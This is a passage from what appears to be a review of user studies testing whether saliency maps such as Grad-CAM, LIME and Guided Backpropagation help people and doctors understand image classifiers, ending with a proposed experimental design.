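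| | Grad-CAM, network right | Grad-CAM, network wrong | BagNet, network right | BagNet, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | 72% | 67% | 76% | 58% |
| Chose the correct class (chance: 25%) | 71% | 26% | 46% | 32% |
| Chose the class the network predicted (chance: 25%) | 69% | 54% | 50% | 30% |

People who saw a Grad-CAM map believed two thirds of the wrong predictions. The 26% is weaker evidence against the maps than it seems, because a faithful map of a wrong decision should show the evidence that led the network to the wrong class. People identified that class 54% of the time.

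BagNet's heatmaps are faithful by construction, since the network adds up each heatmap and predicts the class with the highest total. Participants only had to pick the heatmap with the most red, but they did so just 30% of the time when the network was wrong, probably because the four heatmaps looked too similar.

People still wanted explanations. They said that a network without any would have to be 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it. (*HIVE* also covers networks that compare images with stored examples. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that those tests hid part of how such networks decide.)

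Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people whether ResNet-34's label for a photograph was correct. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence, and most also saw either a map or three similar training photographs. One type of map came from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
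|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On a set that included many deliberately altered photographs, Grad-CAM was no more useful than a map that contained no information about the network. When Nguyen and colleagues used only unaltered ImageNet photographs and weighted them by how often each type occurs, maps raised people's accuracy by up to four points over confidence scores alone. But the map with no information about the network also helped, so the improvement may not have come from people understanding the network better.

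### Three evaluations of the same maps

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared LIME, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation using ratings, tasks and automatic scores. Their 166 participants (168 elsewhere in the paper) were graduates in information or communication technology, and each saw maps from only one method. In each of 12 rounds, participants looked at three photographs of one ImageNet class, each with its map. They estimated how often ResNet-50 classified that class correctly, then predicted which of six more photographs it would get right.

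| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps (1–5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1–5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the network (1–5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
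| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Entropy (lower means more concise) | 10.5 | 9.3 | 10.1 |
| Sparseness | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Change after tiny image changes (lower is better) | 0.91 | 1.67 | 0.90 |
| Importance inside the object's box (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Monotonicity measures how well a map's values match the rise in probability as pixels return to the image.

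The results differed across the three kinds of evaluation. The ratings showed no significant differences, but Grad-CAM led to the best estimates of accuracy. Its advantage was about 0.4 standard deviations over Guided Backpropagation and 0.6 over LIME, judging by the confidence intervals. For single photographs, only its advantage over LIME was significant. Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven automatic scores.

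It probably led on five. Kares and colleagues treat low sparseness as better, which makes Grad-CAM the most concise method. But sparseness ranks the three methods in the opposite order from entropy, as expected if a high value means that importance is concentrated on few pixels. The standard software they used appears to define sparseness that way.

Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most. This advice is risky because the method can produce almost the same map whichever class it is supposed to explain, and its lead on the deletion test may arise because that test can favour speckled maps like the ones it produces. Grad-CAM led on the insertion test, which can favour compact maps.

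The study had no group without maps, so it can't show that any of the three methods helped. ResNet-50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so if the test photographs were typical, someone who always predicted that the network would be right would have been wrong only about 25% of the time. The display may also have favoured Grad-CAM, whose maps lay over a clearly visible photograph. LIME's photograph was faint, and Guided Backpropagation had none behind the map, although all groups saw the original photograph above the map.

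### Doctors using maps

Studies of doctors show a similar gap between ratings and performance. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, clinicians generally rate heatmaps favorably. But in one of the more rigorous studies it covers, 35 neurosurgeons made the right diagnosis 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. Most of the gain came from the prediction. When the explanations led the surgeons to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

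*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a larger benefit. Three radiologists' accuracy on 912 CT images rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM, and they read the scans about 25% faster. But they always read each scan without the map first, so they were seeing it for the second time when they used the map. The map may also have shown where the network had detected a tumour, which could help a radiologist without explaining the network's decision.

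*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* separates these effects better. Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper, looked for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. They did one task without AI support, one with the network's prediction and confidence, and one that also had boxes around the most important regions. Comparing the last two tasks isolates what the explanation adds to the prediction.

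### Do faithfulness scores predict usefulness?

The evidence so far suggests that automatic scores predict usefulness poorly. Colin and colleagues compared the usefulness of their six methods with deletion scores and found no positive relationship, and perhaps a weak negative one. Overlap with marked objects was only slightly better. Nguyen and colleagues found that its correlation with people's accuracy was at most 0.22, and Kim and colleagues found correlations near zero with people's confidence in a prediction.

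The deletion metric can favour speckled maps, which people may find hard to read. A negative relationship between faithfulness, as measured by deletion, and how much people learn from the maps could therefore come from the shape of the maps, so it does not show that faithfulness itself is irrelevant.

Within each method, Kares and colleagues checked whether people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps scored better. Estimates were better for classes with better deletion scores for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, and for classes with greater overlap for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. But estimates were worse for classes with better insertion scores for LIME, and for classes with better monotonicity for Guided Backpropagation. More concise maps, as measured by entropy, were associated with better estimates for Guided Backpropagation and worse ones for Grad-CAM. For Grad-CAM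 and LIME, people did better with maps that changed more after tiny changes to the image.

Kares and colleagues call these results counterintuitive, but the results may be weak evidence about the maps. The study used only 12 classes, and the analysis allowed for differences between people but not between classes. Suppose everyone guesses an accuracy of 75% for every class. Their error is 5 points for a class with a true accuracy of 80% and 35 points for one with 40%. Any score that happens to be higher for the harder class will then seem to make people's estimates worse, even if nobody looked at the maps.

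### Testing the map and the reader together

Researchers could test faithfulness and usefulness in one study by starting with a network already verified to rely on a planted watermark. One group of participants would see no maps, another would see maps that mark the watermark, and a third would see equally neat maps that falsely mark the animal. Every group would get the same predictions and confidence values. Afterwards, all participants would predict the network's output for new photographs without seeing maps. Half of these photographs would have the watermark removed.

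Some possible results, with invented figures, show what such a study could distinguish:

| No map | True map | False map | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 30% | People learn from the maps, so a false one does harm. |
| 50% | 51% | 50% | People cannot use even a correct map. |
| 50% | 65% | 65% | Something other than the map's content helps, such as closer attention. |

Elisha and colleagues distinguish between questions that a map can answer, such as why the network chose "husky" and not "shih-tzu", and participants would also have to know which one their map answers. Recording people's confidence would show whether false maps make them surer of wrong answers, and using many classes would avoid drawing conclusions from only 12.

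The experiment with captioned photographs in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* came close to this design, because the researchers knew roughly what the networks relied on. But participants saw only maps from existing methods, so their score of 52% could mean that the maps were wrong or that people misread correct ones. A further group could see Grad-CAM's own maps. Comparing its score with the scores for the true and false maps would help to distinguish these explanations.
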